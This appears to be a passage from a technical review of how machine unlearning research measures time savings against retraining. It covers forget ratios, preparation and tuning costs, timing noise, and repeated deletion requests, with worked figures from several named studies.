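At r = 75%, all five methods took longer than retraining and produced less accurate models (53% to 60.2%, compared with 83% for retraining), so there would be no reason to use any of them.

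The percentage reduction fell steeply because SRAGU took longer while retraining got faster. Between r = 10% and r = 75%, SRAGU's time rose about fivefold, from 210 to 1,070 seconds, and retraining's time fell to less than a third. SRAGU's time as a share of retraining time therefore rose about eighteenfold. If retraining had still taken 3,600 seconds, SRAGU would have saved 70.3% at r = 75%.

Linear interpolation between the measurements puts the break-even point at about r = 53% for AGU and r = 74% for SRAGU, with the other three methods in between. These are well below the 91% in the worked example, mostly because the methods already took 6% to 17% of retraining's time at r = 10%, compared with 1.1% for the example's ten epochs on the forget set.

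The exact figures deserve some caution, because parts of the study don't fit together:

- The retraining times are exactly 4,000 seconds multiplied by (1 − r). Partohaghighi and colleagues describe retraining with early stopping, which would be unlikely to give such neat results, so the times look rounded or calculated.
- For what appears to be the same experiment, with 10% of CIFAR-10 removed by the same rule, the retrained model's accuracy is 67.91% in one table, 74.25% in another and 91.21% in a third.
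- At r = 75%, SISA's total is 8,300 gradient calculations, counted one per example. That is too few for even one pass over the 12,500 remaining images, although deleting three quarters of the data should affect practically every shard.
- Partohaghighi and colleagues attribute SRAGU's slower average time to its extra analysis of every layer, but it would have to do this on CIFAR-10 too, where it was faster than AGU.

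The general pattern is still credible because it follows arithmetically for any method whose work grows with the forget set. Partohaghighi and colleagues' results are better evidence that time savings shrink at high unlearning ratios than of the ratio at which a particular method stops saving time.

Most papers report savings at a single forget ratio, often 10%. To rescale the percentage to another ratio, a reader needs to know whether the method trains on the retain set, the forget set or both.

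### Initial training as the reference

Some researchers compare unlearning time with the original model's training time. Schoepf, Mozer and colleagues (2025) do this in *Redirection for Erasing Memory (REM)* for methods that remove corrupted training data. Their method, REM, steers the influence of the corrupted data into extra neurons and discards them. On CIFAR-10, REM took 10.7% of the initial training time on average, compared with 24.7% for Bad Teacher (which Khan calls Bad Distillation), 14.0% for SCRUB and 0.2% for gradient ascent.

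Initial training is a convenient reference, because a developer who kept the training log already knows how long it took and doesn't have to retrain anything. It may also be the only one available for a large language model that nobody can afford to retrain. But it processes the forget set as well as the retain set, so it takes longer than retraining and makes the saving look larger. If the number of epochs is the same and overhead is negligible, the conversion is

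relative time reduction = 1 − (unlearning time ÷ initial training time) ÷ (1 − r).

The correction is small here because the forget set is at most about 2% of the dataset. Schoepf and colleagues corrupted 1,000 training images and gave the methods between 10% and 100% of them as the forget set. REM's saving of 89.3% against initial training becomes at least 89.1% against retraining. At r = 50%, however, a method that took 10.7% of the initial training time would take 21.4% of the retraining time, so its saving would fall from 89.3% to 78.6%.

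These figures also reflect the training schedule. Schoepf and colleagues trained the original models for 40 epochs and limited unlearning to ten, or 25% of that. Bad Teacher's 24.7% suggests that it used nearly all ten epochs. The forget set averaged about 550 images across the experiments, so ten passes of gradient ascent over it would be 0.28% of the 2 million example-passes in the original training, close to the 0.2% they measured.

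### Long runs and time limits

A target speed-up can also depend on how long retraining takes. For *ERASE*, a benchmark for unlearning in recommender systems, Lubitzsch, de Rijke and Schelter (2026) interviewed team leaders at European companies whose systems serve millions of users. Some of these companies' models take up to a day to retrain. The researchers concluded that unlearning should be about 1,000 times as fast as retraining, a relative time reduction of 99.9%, so that it takes minutes.

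For a model that takes a day to retrain, a 99.9% time reduction means unlearning in 86 seconds. For a model that retrains in an hour, the same target means unlearning in 3.6 seconds. If 86 seconds is fast enough for the company with the first model, it is probably fast enough for the company with the second, although the reduction would be only 97.6%. When a company needs to process a deletion within a certain time, a limit in seconds describes that requirement better than a percentage.

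Stopping a long retraining run at a time limit also makes the saving look smaller than it is. Suppose retraining would take 50 hours and unlearning takes five, a saving of 90%. If researchers stop retraining after 24 hours and use that as T_r, the calculated saving falls to 79.2%. They can still report this as a lower bound, "at least 79.2%", because the full run would have taken longer. They should not average it with savings from completed runs as if it were an ordinary measurement.

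The time limit also affects the comparison of behaviour. A model whose retraining was stopped halfway may be less accurate than a fully retrained one, so an unlearned model could match or beat it and still perform poorly. Researchers who impose a limit need to check whether the retrained model's accuracy had levelled off when training stopped. If it had, the planned schedule was longer than necessary, and the shorter time may be the fairer reference.

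### Slow and fast training recipes

Even without a time limit, different researchers can take very different amounts of time to retrain the same kind of model. Khan used SCRUB to remove 10% of CIFAR-10 from a ResNet-18, and so did Partohaghighi and colleagues. In Khan's experiment, SCRUB took 236 seconds and retraining took 1,132, a relative time reduction of 79.2%. In the experiment by Partohaghighi and colleagues, SCRUB took 438 seconds and retraining took 3,600, a reduction of 87.8%. The slower SCRUB run has the higher percentage because retraining took more than three times as long. A difference in hardware would change the unlearning and retraining times by roughly the same factor, so the gap between the percentages probably comes from the training schedules or the software.

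How a faster training recipe affects the percentage depends on how it saves time. Lower-precision arithmetic, faster data loading and better use of the graphics card reduce the time spent on each example. If researchers apply these improvements to both retraining and unlearning, both times fall and the percentage barely changes. Applying them only to unlearning would exaggerate the saving.

A better learning-rate schedule or optimiser can reduce the number of epochs that retraining needs, but it may not help unlearning at all. If retraining reached the same accuracy in 20 epochs instead of 100, a method that fine-tunes for ten epochs would save 50% of the retraining time instead of 90%. If retraining needed only ten epochs, the method would save nothing.

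The choice of reference recipe isn't obvious. Bourtoule and colleagues retrain with all the original settings. This is the right choice for judging behaviour, because the question is what the original training procedure would have produced without the forget set. A different recipe could change the model's behaviour for reasons unrelated to forgetting.

Someone who has to honour a deletion request can retrain with any recipe that gives a good model, so their real alternative to unlearning is the fastest adequate recipe, even if the original developers used a slower one. A time saving measured against a slow recipe partly reflects how inefficient that recipe was. But finding a faster recipe takes time and expertise, and an owner who has only the original training script may reasonably use it as the reference. Where a faster recipe is available, researchers could report the saving against both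 the original recipe and the faster one.

The retrained model's accuracy gives some indication of how good the training recipe was. After 19 minutes of training, Khan's retrained ResNet-18 classified 100% of the retain images correctly but only 86.8% of the test images. The retrained CIFAR-10 classifier in the AMUN study, also trained with a random 10% of the data removed, reached 94.3% on test images. The two studies used different setups, but the gap suggests that Khan's recipe could be improved. A recipe capable of 94% would probably pass 87% well before it finished, and a run that stopped there might be much shorter.

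A direct test is to retrain for only as long as unlearning takes and compare the two models. If the briefly retrained model is just as accurate, unlearning has saved no time. Khan's experiments with Blend come close to this test, although they shorten retraining by using less data, not fewer epochs. With one class removed from CIFAR-10, retraining ResNet-18 on the reduced data took 225 seconds and achieved 62.5% test accuracy, while pruning on the original retain set took about as long (236 seconds) and achieved 77.4%. Retraining on all the retained images for fewer epochs might have been more accurate than retraining on the reduced data.

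## What is counted as unlearning time

In *Rewind-to-Delete*, Mu and Klabjan (2024) timed an unlearning method called Hessian-Free on a model trained on hospital data. It removed records in 0.01 seconds, compared with about four minutes for ordinary training. But the method collects extra information throughout the original training, which lengthens that training to more than five and a half hours. The relative time reduction is above 99.99% if the clock starts when the deletion request arrives. If the extra training time is included, a single deletion takes about as long as 87 retraining runs.

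A measure of unlearning efficiency can count only the work that starts once a deletion request arrives, or it can also count all preparation, extra training and storage. Most published savings are based on the narrower measure, and they often leave out part of that work too.

### The work behind one deletion

A single deletion can involve seven kinds of work, and papers usually time only two or three of them.

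| Work | What it involves | Usually in the reported time? |
|---|---|---|
| Changes to the original training | Training in shards, or recording extra information at each step | No |
| Storage | Keeping checkpoints or gradients until a request arrives | No, though some papers give the size |
| Preprocessing | Condensing the retain set, or scoring the model's weights | Sometimes |
| Update | Changing the weights to remove the forget set's influence | Yes |
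| Repair | Training on retained data to recover lost accuracy | Yes, if it is part of the method |
| Hyperparameter search | Trying several learning rates and other settings | No |
| Verification | Testing forgetting and accuracy, sometimes against a retrained model | No |

The update is sometimes useless without the work around it. Vahedifar, Bozorgtabar and Zhang (2026), in *Learning with Unlearning*, propose a method, LwU, that handles a deletion in four steps:

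1. Score every weight by how strongly it affects the model's error on the forget set and on a small sample of the retain set.
2. Reset the weights that matter mainly for the forget set to random values.
3. Adjust the weights that matter for both sets, so that the error on the forget set rises with little effect on the retained sample.
4. Train on the retained sample to repair the damage, using the model from before the deletion as a guide.

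Resetting the weights takes almost no time, but the model isn't fit for use until the repair is finished.

How long the repair takes depends on how much accuracy the owner wants back. In *PRUNE*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested Amnesiac Machine Learning, which records how each batch of training examples changed the weights. To delete an example, it subtracts the changes made by every batch that contained it, then briefly trains the model to recover accuracy. After the method had removed 500 of the 60,000 handwritten digits in MNIST, test accuracy was still 12.6 percentage points below its original level. Longer repair might have recovered more accuracy, but it would also have increased the unlearning time.

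### Equal unlearning compute and equal total cost

Some methods prepare for deletion while the model trains, and others start from an ordinary finished model. Partohaghighi and colleagues define two budgets for comparing them.

Under *equal unlearning compute*, every method that starts from a finished model gets the same maximum number of steps, the same batch size and the same stopping rule. Methods that prepare in advance follow their normal deletion procedure, and timing starts when the request arrives. *Equal total cost* also counts their preparation. SISA, the sharded method, needs about twice the ordinary training time and 9 GB of storage, while Amnesiac Machine Learning needs about 1.5 times the training time and 8 GB.

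Partohaghighi and colleagues mostly report results for equal unlearning compute, but their overhead figures allow a rough estimate of total time. The table gives this estimate for one request to remove 10% of CIFAR-10, where retraining took 3,600 seconds. It assumes that ordinary training takes 4,000 seconds, because their retraining times are all 4,000 × (1 − r), where r is the fraction of data removed. SRAGU, their own method, needs no preparation.

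| Method | Deletion time | Extra training | Time reduction, deletion only | Time reduction, extra training included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SISA | 48 s | 4,000 s | 98.7% | −12.4% |
| Amnesiac Machine Learning | 58 s | 2,000 s | 98.4% | 42.8% |
| SRAGU | 210 s | none | 94.2% | 94.2% |

SISA drops from first place to last when the measured time includes training done before the deletion request, because sharding and checkpointing do much of their work at that stage. This extra training happens only once, however, so it adds less time per deletion if many requests follow.

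The appropriate budget depends on the decision. Someone who must complete each deletion within an hour needs the deletion time, while someone choosing how to train a new model needs the total. An owner who has already trained a model in the ordinary way can't use SISA without training again, so this preparation comes after the request and counts as part of the deletion time.

Storage isn't measured in seconds, so papers have to report it separately. A few gigabytes cost little to keep, but Li and colleagues warn that recorded training information may leak private data. The owner would also have to find and erase every stored checkpoint that the deleted examples had influenced, or their influence would remain in storage.

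### When preparation changes the verdict

Preprocessing can cancel a saving even when it takes much less time than training. With the time spent merging similar images included, the results for Khan's Blend ranged from an 8.4% gain to a 14.2% slowdown, depending on the forgetting task. If those figures are changes in running time, Blend would change a relative time reduction of 50% to 54.2% in the better case and 42.9% in the worse one. If only the fine-tuning were timed, Blend would appear to save time in both cases.

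Preparation matters much more for Hessian-Free, which stores a vector for each training example and adds the relevant vectors to the weights when a request arrives. Mu and Klabjan compared it with their own method, Rewind-to-Delete, which goes back to an earlier checkpoint and continues training without the forget set. They also tested Constrained Newton Step, which makes one large correction using second derivatives. Their two tasks were predicting the length of hospital stays and classifying celebrity photographs by gender.

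| Method | Hospital: training | Hospital: unlearning | Photographs: training | Photographs: unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewind-to-Delete, shorter rewind | 231 s | 58 s | 4.57 h | 0.91 h |
| Hessian-Free | 5.65 h | 0.01 s | 4.23 days | under 0.01 h |
| Constrained Newton Step | 266 s | 294 s | 0.58 h | 0.32 h |

Hessian-Free needed 88 times as much training time as Rewind-to-Delete on the hospital data and 22 times as much on the photographs, even though it trained for far fewer epochs. The method would be hard to justify for one deletion, but it could suit an owner who needs almost immediate removal and can accept days of preparation.

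The photograph results also show that restricting how the original model is trained is a disadvantage, even when the method adds no work to that training. Rewind-to-Delete saved 80% of its own training time, compared with 45% for Constrained Newton Step. But it took 55 minutes to unlearn, while Constrained Newton Step needed only 35 minutes to train a model from scratch. The two original models performed about equally well on test data. Rewind-to-Delete's guarantee covers only models trained with plain gradient descent, whereas Constrained Newton Step allows faster optimisers. An owner free to choose any training recipe could therefore have retrained with the faster one in less time than Rewind-to-Delete took to unlearn.

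The method in *TrustErase* (Hendrix, Russo and colleagues, 2026) does nearly all the work of unlearning during training. It attaches a small set of extra weights to an image classifier, along with a fixed matrix that controls how the classifier uses them. For CIFAR-10, it trains with 11 of these matrices at once, one for recognising all ten classes and one for leaving out each class. Deleting a class then only requires switching to the matrix that leaves it out, which is effectively instant.

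Training with TrustErase took 62.53 minutes on an Nvidia H100, a data-centre graphics card, about 32 minutes more than the competing methods took on average for training and unlearning combined. TrustErase has a relative time reduction of practically 100% if only deletion time is counted, but it takes longer in total for a single deletion.

The competing methods also look slow on these numbers. Training and unlearning together took them about 30.5 minutes on average. Unlearning took 18.9 minutes of that, leaving about 11.6 for training. If that is right, the average competitor took at least 60% longer to unlearn a class than a new training run would have taken. Training once and then retraining would have taken about 23 minutes, less than either alternative. Hendrix and colleagues ran the competing methods for ten epochs of unlearning, as many as they used for training, so it isn't surprising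 that unlearning saved no time.

Li and colleagues account for preparation by dividing the training time and the unlearning time by the time needed to train from scratch, then adding the results. The sum includes the extra training time that SISA and Amnesiac Machine Learning need, which deletion time alone leaves out. Their own method, PRUNE, needs no special training. It adds a small patch network that makes the model misclassify the chosen examples.

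However, the sum also includes the ordinary training that every model needs, which makes the methods look more alike. Retraining scores about 2 on this scale because it counts training both the original model and its replacement. PRUNE took 83% of the standard training time to forget 300 MNIST digits, so it scores about 1.83. It saves 17% of the retraining time but only 8.5% of the sum. Even a method that deleted data instantly would save no more than 50%. Counting only the training time beyond the ordinary amount avoids this problem.

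### Preparing for a request that researchers already know

Experiments can understate preparation time because the researchers choose the forget set themselves. A developer who trains a model today doesn't know which examples someone will ask to delete next year, so has to prepare for all of them.

The extra training time for Amnesiac Machine Learning grew with the number of examples that Li and colleagues planned to remove, because the method computed and saved parameter changes only for batches containing those examples. They point out that real removal requests are unpredictable, so a developer would have to record every batch, which would take much longer.

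Mu and Klabjan also ran a reduced version of Hessian-Free that prepared vectors only for the examples they intended to delete, about 2% of the photographs. Even this needed at least 29 GB of graphics memory. The model has about 11.2 million weights and the training set has 32,000 photographs, so storing a vector for every photograph would take about 1.4 terabytes at four bytes per number. The factors of 22 and 88 are therefore probably underestimates for a system that has to be ready for any deletion request.

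TrustErase also depends on planning. It can remove the ten CIFAR-10 classes instantly because it was trained for those ten deletions. For combinations of classes, another network learns to merge the existing matrices. Hendrix and colleagues put this second round of training at one day or less, and the owner can run it after the model is in use. The method doesn't cover an arbitrary set of photographs that nobody planned for, so its instant deletion time doesn't apply to most individual erasure requests.

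### The cost of tuning

Unlearning methods have settings such as the learning rate, the number of epochs and the balance between forgetting and retaining. Researchers often try several combinations and report only the time of the best run. Retraining needs little of this tuning because it can reuse the settings from the original training.

If every trial takes equally long, the total unlearning time including tuning is the number of trials multiplied by the time for one run. Suppose one run takes 5% of the retraining time. A paper that counts only the final run would report a relative time reduction of 95%. But if finding the settings took 20 trials, including the final run, the total was 20 × 5% = 100% of the retraining time, and the first deletion saved no time. In general, the saving disappears when the number of trials equals the method's speed-up factor.

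In *UnlearningSoup*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how long it takes to tune unlearning methods for language models, in GPU-hours (one graphics card running for one hour). They ran seven trials for each of seven methods on TOFU, a benchmark in which models forget facts about invented authors. A single run of GradDiff, which combines gradient ascent on the forget set with ordinary training on retained examples, took 10.45 minutes on a Llama model with about a billion weights. The whole search took 1.27 GPU-hours, or 76 minutes, about 7.3 times as long. For NPO, a variant meant to do less damage to the model, the search took 8.4 GPU-hours on a Llama model with eight billion weights.

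The search has to evaluate every trial because the training loss poorly predicts the result. Yang and colleagues found that the loss kept changing in the intended direction while the balance between forgetting and retention first improved and then got worse. A full evaluation of the one-billion-parameter model took 2.67 minutes, about a quarter as long as a GradDiff run. To save time, Yang and colleagues used a single measure that took three seconds during the search and ran the full evaluation only on the best trial.

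They also proposed a faster search that trains two unlearned models and blends their weights with the original model's in different proportions. Testing a blend requires no training, so this reduced the search for GradDiff from 76 minutes to 24. That is still more than twice as long as the single run that researchers normally time.

Counting tuning time could also reverse the comparison between TrustErase and its competitors. Hendrix and colleagues searched five learning rates, from 0.000001 to 0.01 in steps of a factor of ten. At an average of 18.9 minutes each, five trials would take about 95 minutes, more than TrustErase's whole training time. Any time spent searching for TrustErase's own settings would also need to be added to its total.

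### Can the settings be reused?

A company that expects many similar deletion requests could tune a method once and reuse the settings, provided they also suit later requests. The tuning would then be preparation, and a time measured on the first deletion with all of the tuning included would overstate how long later deletions take.

Yang and colleagues found that good settings often transferred poorly between models and datasets. When they moved from TOFU to two other benchmarks, they started from the best TOFU settings and still ran five more trials for each method. But their benchmarks differ much more than two erasure requests to the same company might. One new benchmark concerns hazardous knowledge, and the other uses news articles and books. Poor transfer between them doesn't prove that a company would need to tune again for every customer.

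Some evidence also suggests that settings can carry over between models. Partohaghighi and colleagues used the same settings for SRAGU's layer analysis on every model they tested. With 30% of CIFAR-10 removed, the largest difference from the retrained model's predictions was 0.030 for ResNet-18 and 0.034 for the deeper ResNet-34. This evidence covers only SRAGU's own settings, so the learning rate and stopping point could still need adjusting.

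Reusing tuned settings seems reasonable when requests are similar in size and come from the same kind of data, but less so when one request covers ten records and the next a tenth of the dataset. Researchers could test this by tuning on one set of practice requests, then timing and evaluating the method on different requests without further changes. Vahedifar and colleagues used a similar procedure for the continual-learning part of their study, where a model learns new tasks in sequence. They chose settings on half of the classes and applied them unchanged to the other half.

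### Stopping and checking

A method also has to decide when it has forgotten enough, and that decision may itself need a retrained model.

Partohaghighi and colleagues describe comparison with a retrained model as an optional check for analysis. In their experimental settings, however, this comparison is one of two rules for stopping early. It ends a run once every prediction on the forget set is within 0.05 of the retrained model's, measured as the total difference in class probabilities. The other rule ends a run if the weights are within 0.0001 of their starting values. This is unlikely once a method has begun to change the model, so early stopping probably relied on the retrained model.

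With 10% of CIFAR-10 removed, SRAGU finished with a difference of 0.032. The other methods that start from a finished model took more than twice as long and never got below 0.12. SRAGU may have been faster partly because it was the only one that could stop early. But it was also the fastest of them at r = 50%, where none came close to the threshold, so the stopping rule can't explain all of its speed advantage.

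An owner without a retrained model would need another way to choose the stopping point. If the owner retrained a model just to apply this rule, the total time would be SRAGU's 210 seconds plus 3,600 seconds of retraining, and the relative time reduction would be −5.8%.

Deletion time should include any check that an owner must run before releasing each unlearned model, such as measuring accuracy on retained data or running a membership inference attack. It should exclude checks that researchers run only for a paper. For example, a study may retrain a model once to find out whether a method works, and later users can rely on the result. Counting the required checks matters most for very fast methods. A two-minute check would add little to an hour of unlearning, but it would make up almost all of the total time if the deletion itself took 0.01 seconds.

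### Seconds, gradients and GPU-hours

Running time in seconds, often called wall-clock time, includes everything that happens between the start and the end of a run. It also depends on the hardware, the software and any other jobs running on the machine. For a measure that transfers between machines, researchers can count the examples processed, as Bourtoule and colleagues did, or the gradients computed.

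These counts leave out other work, such as grouping images, loading checkpoints or calculating second derivatives. Constrained Newton Step makes a single update, so counting updates would make it look almost instant. On the hospital data, that update took 294 seconds, longer than the 266 seconds of training. Gradients can also differ in how much computation they need. PRUNE changes only a network's final layers, and a gradient for those layers needs less than one for the whole network.

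Reporting both seconds and gradient counts lets readers check one against the other, provided that the researchers measured them separately. Partohaghighi and colleagues report both for each method. With 30% of CIFAR-10 removed, their figures give exactly 100 gradients per second for all five methods that start from a trained model, even though these methods do different kinds of additional work. The researchers probably calculated one set of figures from the other, so the agreement between them doesn't confirm either.

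Parallel hardware reduces wall-clock time without reducing the amount of computation. If a deletion affects ten SISA shards, ten GPUs can retrain them in about the time one GPU needs for one shard. The seven tuning trials for NPO on the larger Llama model could run on seven GPUs and finish in about 1.2 hours, but they would still use 8.4 GPU-hours. Wall-clock time is the right unit for checking whether unlearning meets a deadline, but the computing bill depends on GPU-hours. A relative time reduction based on wall-clock time is misleading if unlearning ran on more GPUs than retraining did.

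GPU-hours are comparable only when measured on the same type of card. Mu and Klabjan had cards with 12 GB and 48 GB of memory, and ran all their timing comparisons on the 48 GB type. The 12 GB type had too little memory to run Hessian-Free on the photographs. A method's memory needs can therefore require a more expensive machine, which a comparison on a single large card won't show.

### Warm-up and noise

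The first steps on a graphics card are often slower than later ones because the software has to reserve memory and prepare its calculations. Five seconds of warm-up would add 50% to a ten-second unlearning run but only 0.5% to a 1,000-second retraining run. Researchers can run a few untimed steps first if they want to measure a system that is already running. If the owner would have to start the system for each deletion, the measured time should include the warm-up.

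Very fast methods are also easy to mistime. A program usually sends work to the graphics card and continues without waiting. A timer that stops before the card has finished may record only how long it took to issue the instructions. The program needs to wait for the card to finish its pending work before reading the clock, both at the start and at the end of the measurement.

Even careful timings vary from run to run. Different random seeds can change the starting weights, the order of the examples and when a stopping rule takes effect. Partohaghighi and colleagues averaged their main running times over five seeds and found standard deviations between 5% and 8% of the mean. Vahedifar and colleagues used a shared graphics card, and their standard deviations were 21% to 72% of the mean. Other people's jobs can occupy a shared card during part of one run but not the next.

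Much of this noise is hard to see in the percentage, as are differences between fast methods. If a method takes 10% of retraining's time on average, with a standard deviation of 72% of its own mean running time, then the range within one standard deviation of the mean corresponds to a relative time reduction of 82.8% to 97.2%, or a speed-up factor of 5.8 to 35.7. These timings would be precise enough to show that the method is faster than retraining, but not to rank it against other fast methods.

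Adding runs makes the average times more precise, but only slowly. If two methods take about equally long, reducing the standard error of the difference between their average times to 10% of that time requires nine runs of each method when the standard deviation is 21%, and 104 when it is 72%. Reserving the card for the timing runs would usually take fewer resources than adding runs. If that isn't possible, alternating between methods at least prevents a period of heavy use from slowing only one of them, and the median is less sensitive than the mean to a few badly delayed runs.

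## When deletion requests keep arriving

A company can handle all its waiting deletion requests with one retraining run by leaving out every example it has been asked to delete. An unlearning method that handles requests one at a time has to run once for each. Relative time reduction compares one unlearning run with one retraining run, which is the right comparison for a stream of requests only if the company would otherwise retrain after every request.

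Suppose a company retrains its model once a week, which takes 24 hours, and could instead unlearn each request in one hour.

| Requests in the week | Unlearning time | Saving against one retraining | Saving against a retraining per request |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 hour | 95.8% | 95.8% |
| 10 | 10 hours | 58.3% | 95.8% |
| 24 | 24 hours | 0% | 95.8% |
| 50 | 50 hours | −108.3% | 95.8% |

With 50 requests, unlearning takes more than twice as long as the weekly retraining, although its published figure would still be 95.8%.

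For K requests, unlearning's total cost as a share of retraining's is

(preparation + K × T_u) ÷ (number of retrainings × T_r).

The break-even number of requests depends on how often the company would otherwise retrain:

- If one retraining would serve all K requests, unlearning is cheaper while K is below (T_r − preparation) ÷ T_u.
- If the company would retrain after every request, unlearning is cheaper once K is above preparation ÷ (T_r − T_u).

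Extra requests therefore make unlearning less favourable in one case and more favourable in the other. If there is no preparation, unlearning takes as long as a single retraining once the number of requests reaches the speed-up factor, which is 24 in this example.

### Waiting time and computing time

Companies that run recommender systems usually retrain on a schedule. The team leaders whom Lubitzsch and colleagues interviewed said that deletion requests take effect only at the next weekly or monthly retraining. Unlearning would delete the data earlier but wouldn't save such a company any retraining, so all the computing time it used would be extra.

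In the example, a request that arrives at a random time waits an average of three and a half days for the weekly retraining to start, then another day for it to finish. The longest possible wait is eight days. If 50 requests a week arrive at random times and a single machine unlearns them one by one, each takes about 73 minutes on average, including time in the queue. Unlearning is far better on latency (how soon a request is honoured) but far worse on total computing time. Above 168 requests a week, it would be worse on latency too, because the machine couldn't keep up.

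Latency can also include delays that have little to do with computation. *Exact Federated Continual Unlearning for Ridge Heads on Frozen Foundation Models* (2026) gives an example from federated learning, in which many participants train a shared model. Deleting 20% of the data took about 45 seconds, but the participants spent only about 6 seconds computing. Coordinating them took most of the rest, so eliminating their computation time would have shortened the wait by only about 13%.

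### Spreading preparation over many requests

Preparation that seems excessive for one deletion can save time overall when there are many. In *Making AI Forget You*, Ginart, Guan and colleagues (2019) proposed measuring deletion efficiency by amortised time, the total computing time divided by the number of requests. They showed that for n training examples and m requests, this average must be at least of the order of n ÷ m, because training requires reading the data at least once and that time is spread across the requests. With 50,000 examples, the minimum is of the order of 5,000 example-reads per request for ten requests and 50 for a thousand.

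*Sample-Grained Approximate Unlearning with Provable Per-Sample Bounds* (Xiao, Jin and colleagues, 2026) reports running times for SALA, an add-on for existing unlearning methods. SALA pushes the model's output on each example towards what it would have been with, or without, that example in the training data. The model's owner estimates these targets once and reuses them for every request. Estimating them by training many extra models on different parts of the data takes as long as tens of ordinary training runs. A faster procedure, SMSE, needs only one run. It splits the model into two copies partway through training, trains each on a different half of the data, and then merges them.

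Over eight requests, SALA with SMSE took 461 seconds, 95.3% less than the 9,854 seconds it took to retrain after every request. But each retraining took about 1,230 seconds, so if all eight requests could have waited for a single retraining, the reduction would have been about 63%. The 461 seconds presumably exclude the ordinary part of training, since a full run takes longer.

With the time-consuming preparation, SALA took longer than retraining eight times. If that preparation takes as long as 20 training runs, SALA can save time only after more than 20 requests, and only if the owner would otherwise retrain for each one. It could never be faster than retraining once for the whole batch.

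### Sharded training with one request and with many

In SISA, the sharded method from Bourtoule and colleagues, deleting an example means retraining only its shard's model, from the last checkpoint before training reached the example's slice. With N training examples and S shards, each shard has N ÷ S examples, so sharding alone makes a deletion about S times as fast as retraining on all the data. A deleted example is equally likely to be in any slice, but the later stages of training cover more data and take longer, so on average about two thirds of the shard's training still has to be repeated. Slicing therefore adds a further speed-up of at most 1.5 times, however many slices there are.

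If the company handles K requests one at a time, sharding alone costs about K × N ÷ S examples. With 20 shards, 20 requests cost as much as one full retraining. If it handles them as a batch, each affected shard needs retraining only once, and the expected number of examples is

N × (1 − (1 − 1/S)^K) − K.

The term (1 − 1/S)^K is the chance that a given shard contains none of the K examples. With 20 shards, one request affects 5% of the data, but 39 requests affect 86.5%.

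SISA's reported speed-up was 4.63 on purchase records and 1.36 on ImageNet, both measured against the stricter baseline of a single retraining for the whole batch. The number of requests, rather than the difficulty of the task, accounts for nearly all of the difference. Each experiment deleted 0.003% of the dataset, which is 8 purchase records but 39 ImageNet photographs. The table gives the speed-ups that Bourtoule and colleagues' assumptions imply for 20 shards with 50 slices each.

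| Requests in the batch | Share of shards affected | Expected speed-up | Reported speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0% | 29.7 | |
| 4 | 18.5% | 7.9 | 8.01 (Mini-ImageNet) |
| 8 | 33.7% | 4.2 | 4.63 (Purchase) |
| 18 | 60.3% | 2.2 | 2.45 (SVHN) |
| 39 | 86.5% | 1.4 | 1.36 (ImageNet) |
| 60 | 95.4% | 1.2 | |

Mini-ImageNet, a subset of ImageNet with a tenth as many photographs, had the highest speed-up of the four datasets because it had only four deletion requests. Bourtoule and colleagues put the limit for useful sharding at about three requests per shard, or about 60 in total here.

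The harder tasks lose accuracy because each model trains on only a twentieth of the data. The loss was under two percentage points on the purchase records and house numbers. On ImageNet, top-5 accuracy (how often the right label is among the model's five best guesses) fell by 19.45 points. Adding shards to handle more requests would lower accuracy further.

Bourtoule and colleagues cite evidence that real requests concern only about one in a million records. At that rate, there would be one or two requests for ImageNet's 1.28 million photographs, and the expected speed-up would be 15 to 30 times. But there would be about a thousand requests for a dataset of a billion records, enough to affect every one of 20 shards. A company with that much data would need many more shards, although it would also have more data to put in each. It could also group the people who are most likely to ask for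 deletion into a few small shards, so that most requests affect only those. Bourtoule and colleagues warn that this could make the model's predictions less fair, because people whom a model treats badly may be more likely to ask for deletion.

### ERASE, a benchmark with small, repeated requests

Most experiments delete one large forget set once. Lubitzsch and colleagues point out that earlier recommender benchmarks removed up to 5% of the data at once, whereas real requests are small and keep arriving. For their benchmark, ERASE, they applied each unlearning method repeatedly, each time starting from the model left by the previous deletion. ERASE covers nine datasets, nine recommender models and seven unlearning algorithms, and running it took more than 13,000 GPU-hours.

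The deletion requests come from two scenarios. In the first, individual users ask the system to forget their interactions with sensitive products, such as alcohol for someone with an addiction. Each request covers one user, and together the requests cover 0.01% of the interactions. The measure of success is how many of these users still see a sensitive item in their top 20 recommendations, compared with a retrained model. In the second, the company discovers fake accounts that were promoting certain items and removes them in batches of 256. Unlearning succeeds here if recommendation quality recovers to the retrained model's level.

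Four of the algorithms make a correction based on second derivatives. Of these, SCIF was the most reliable across the benchmark. The other three did well in the 2023 NeurIPS competition. They include Kookmin, which resets a small fraction of the weights and fine-tunes the model, and Seif, which adds random noise before fine-tuning.

Besides the thousandfold speed-up, Lubitzsch and colleagues require a method to be about as effective as retraining, for instance within 1%. Most methods missed this combined target. These are some of SCIF's results, using the best recommender model for each dataset:

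| Data and scenario | Retraining (min) | SCIF, per request or batch (min) | Speed-up | Effectiveness compared with retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RSC15 (shopping clicks), spam | 1,442 | 1.24 | 1,163 | +0.02% |
| 30music (music streams), sensitive items | 1,088 | 1.00 | 1,088 | −9.05 points |
| MovieLens (film ratings), sensitive items | 111 | 0.12 | 922 | −0.92 points |
| Dunnhumby (shopping baskets), spam | 78 | 0.37 | 211 | +5.14% |
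| NowP (songs in social media posts), spam | 1,288 | 129 | 10 | −4.63% |

Only the RSC15 result meets both conditions, and its speed-up may be an underestimate because retraining ran into the benchmark's one-day limit.

Across all ten combinations of dataset and scenario, an algorithm could be applied to the best model in 58 cases. By the published averages, nine of these meet both conditions, but several are unconvincing. In four, recommendation quality fell to less than half the retrained model's. On MovieLens, for example, Seif almost never recommended a sensitive film, but its recommendations were hardly better than random. In a fifth case, on grocery data, the original model with the spam still in it was already within 1% of the retrained model, so leaving it unchanged would also have met both conditions.

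### Does every company need a thousandfold speed-up?

The thousandfold target is based on a retraining run of up to a day. The Dunnhumby model takes 78 minutes to retrain, so a thousandfold speed-up would mean removing each batch of spam in 4.7 seconds. SCIF took 22 seconds, which is far longer than the target but well within the few minutes that the interviewed companies could accept.

Total computing time doesn't justify the target here either. With a speed-up of 211, the company could remove 211 batches, or about 54,000 fake accounts, in the time one retraining takes, but the dataset has only 2,500 users. A thousandfold speed-up would be useful only if the company expected hundreds of batches between retrainings.

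On NowP, SCIF fails by any of these standards. Each batch takes more than two hours, and ten batches take as long as retraining.

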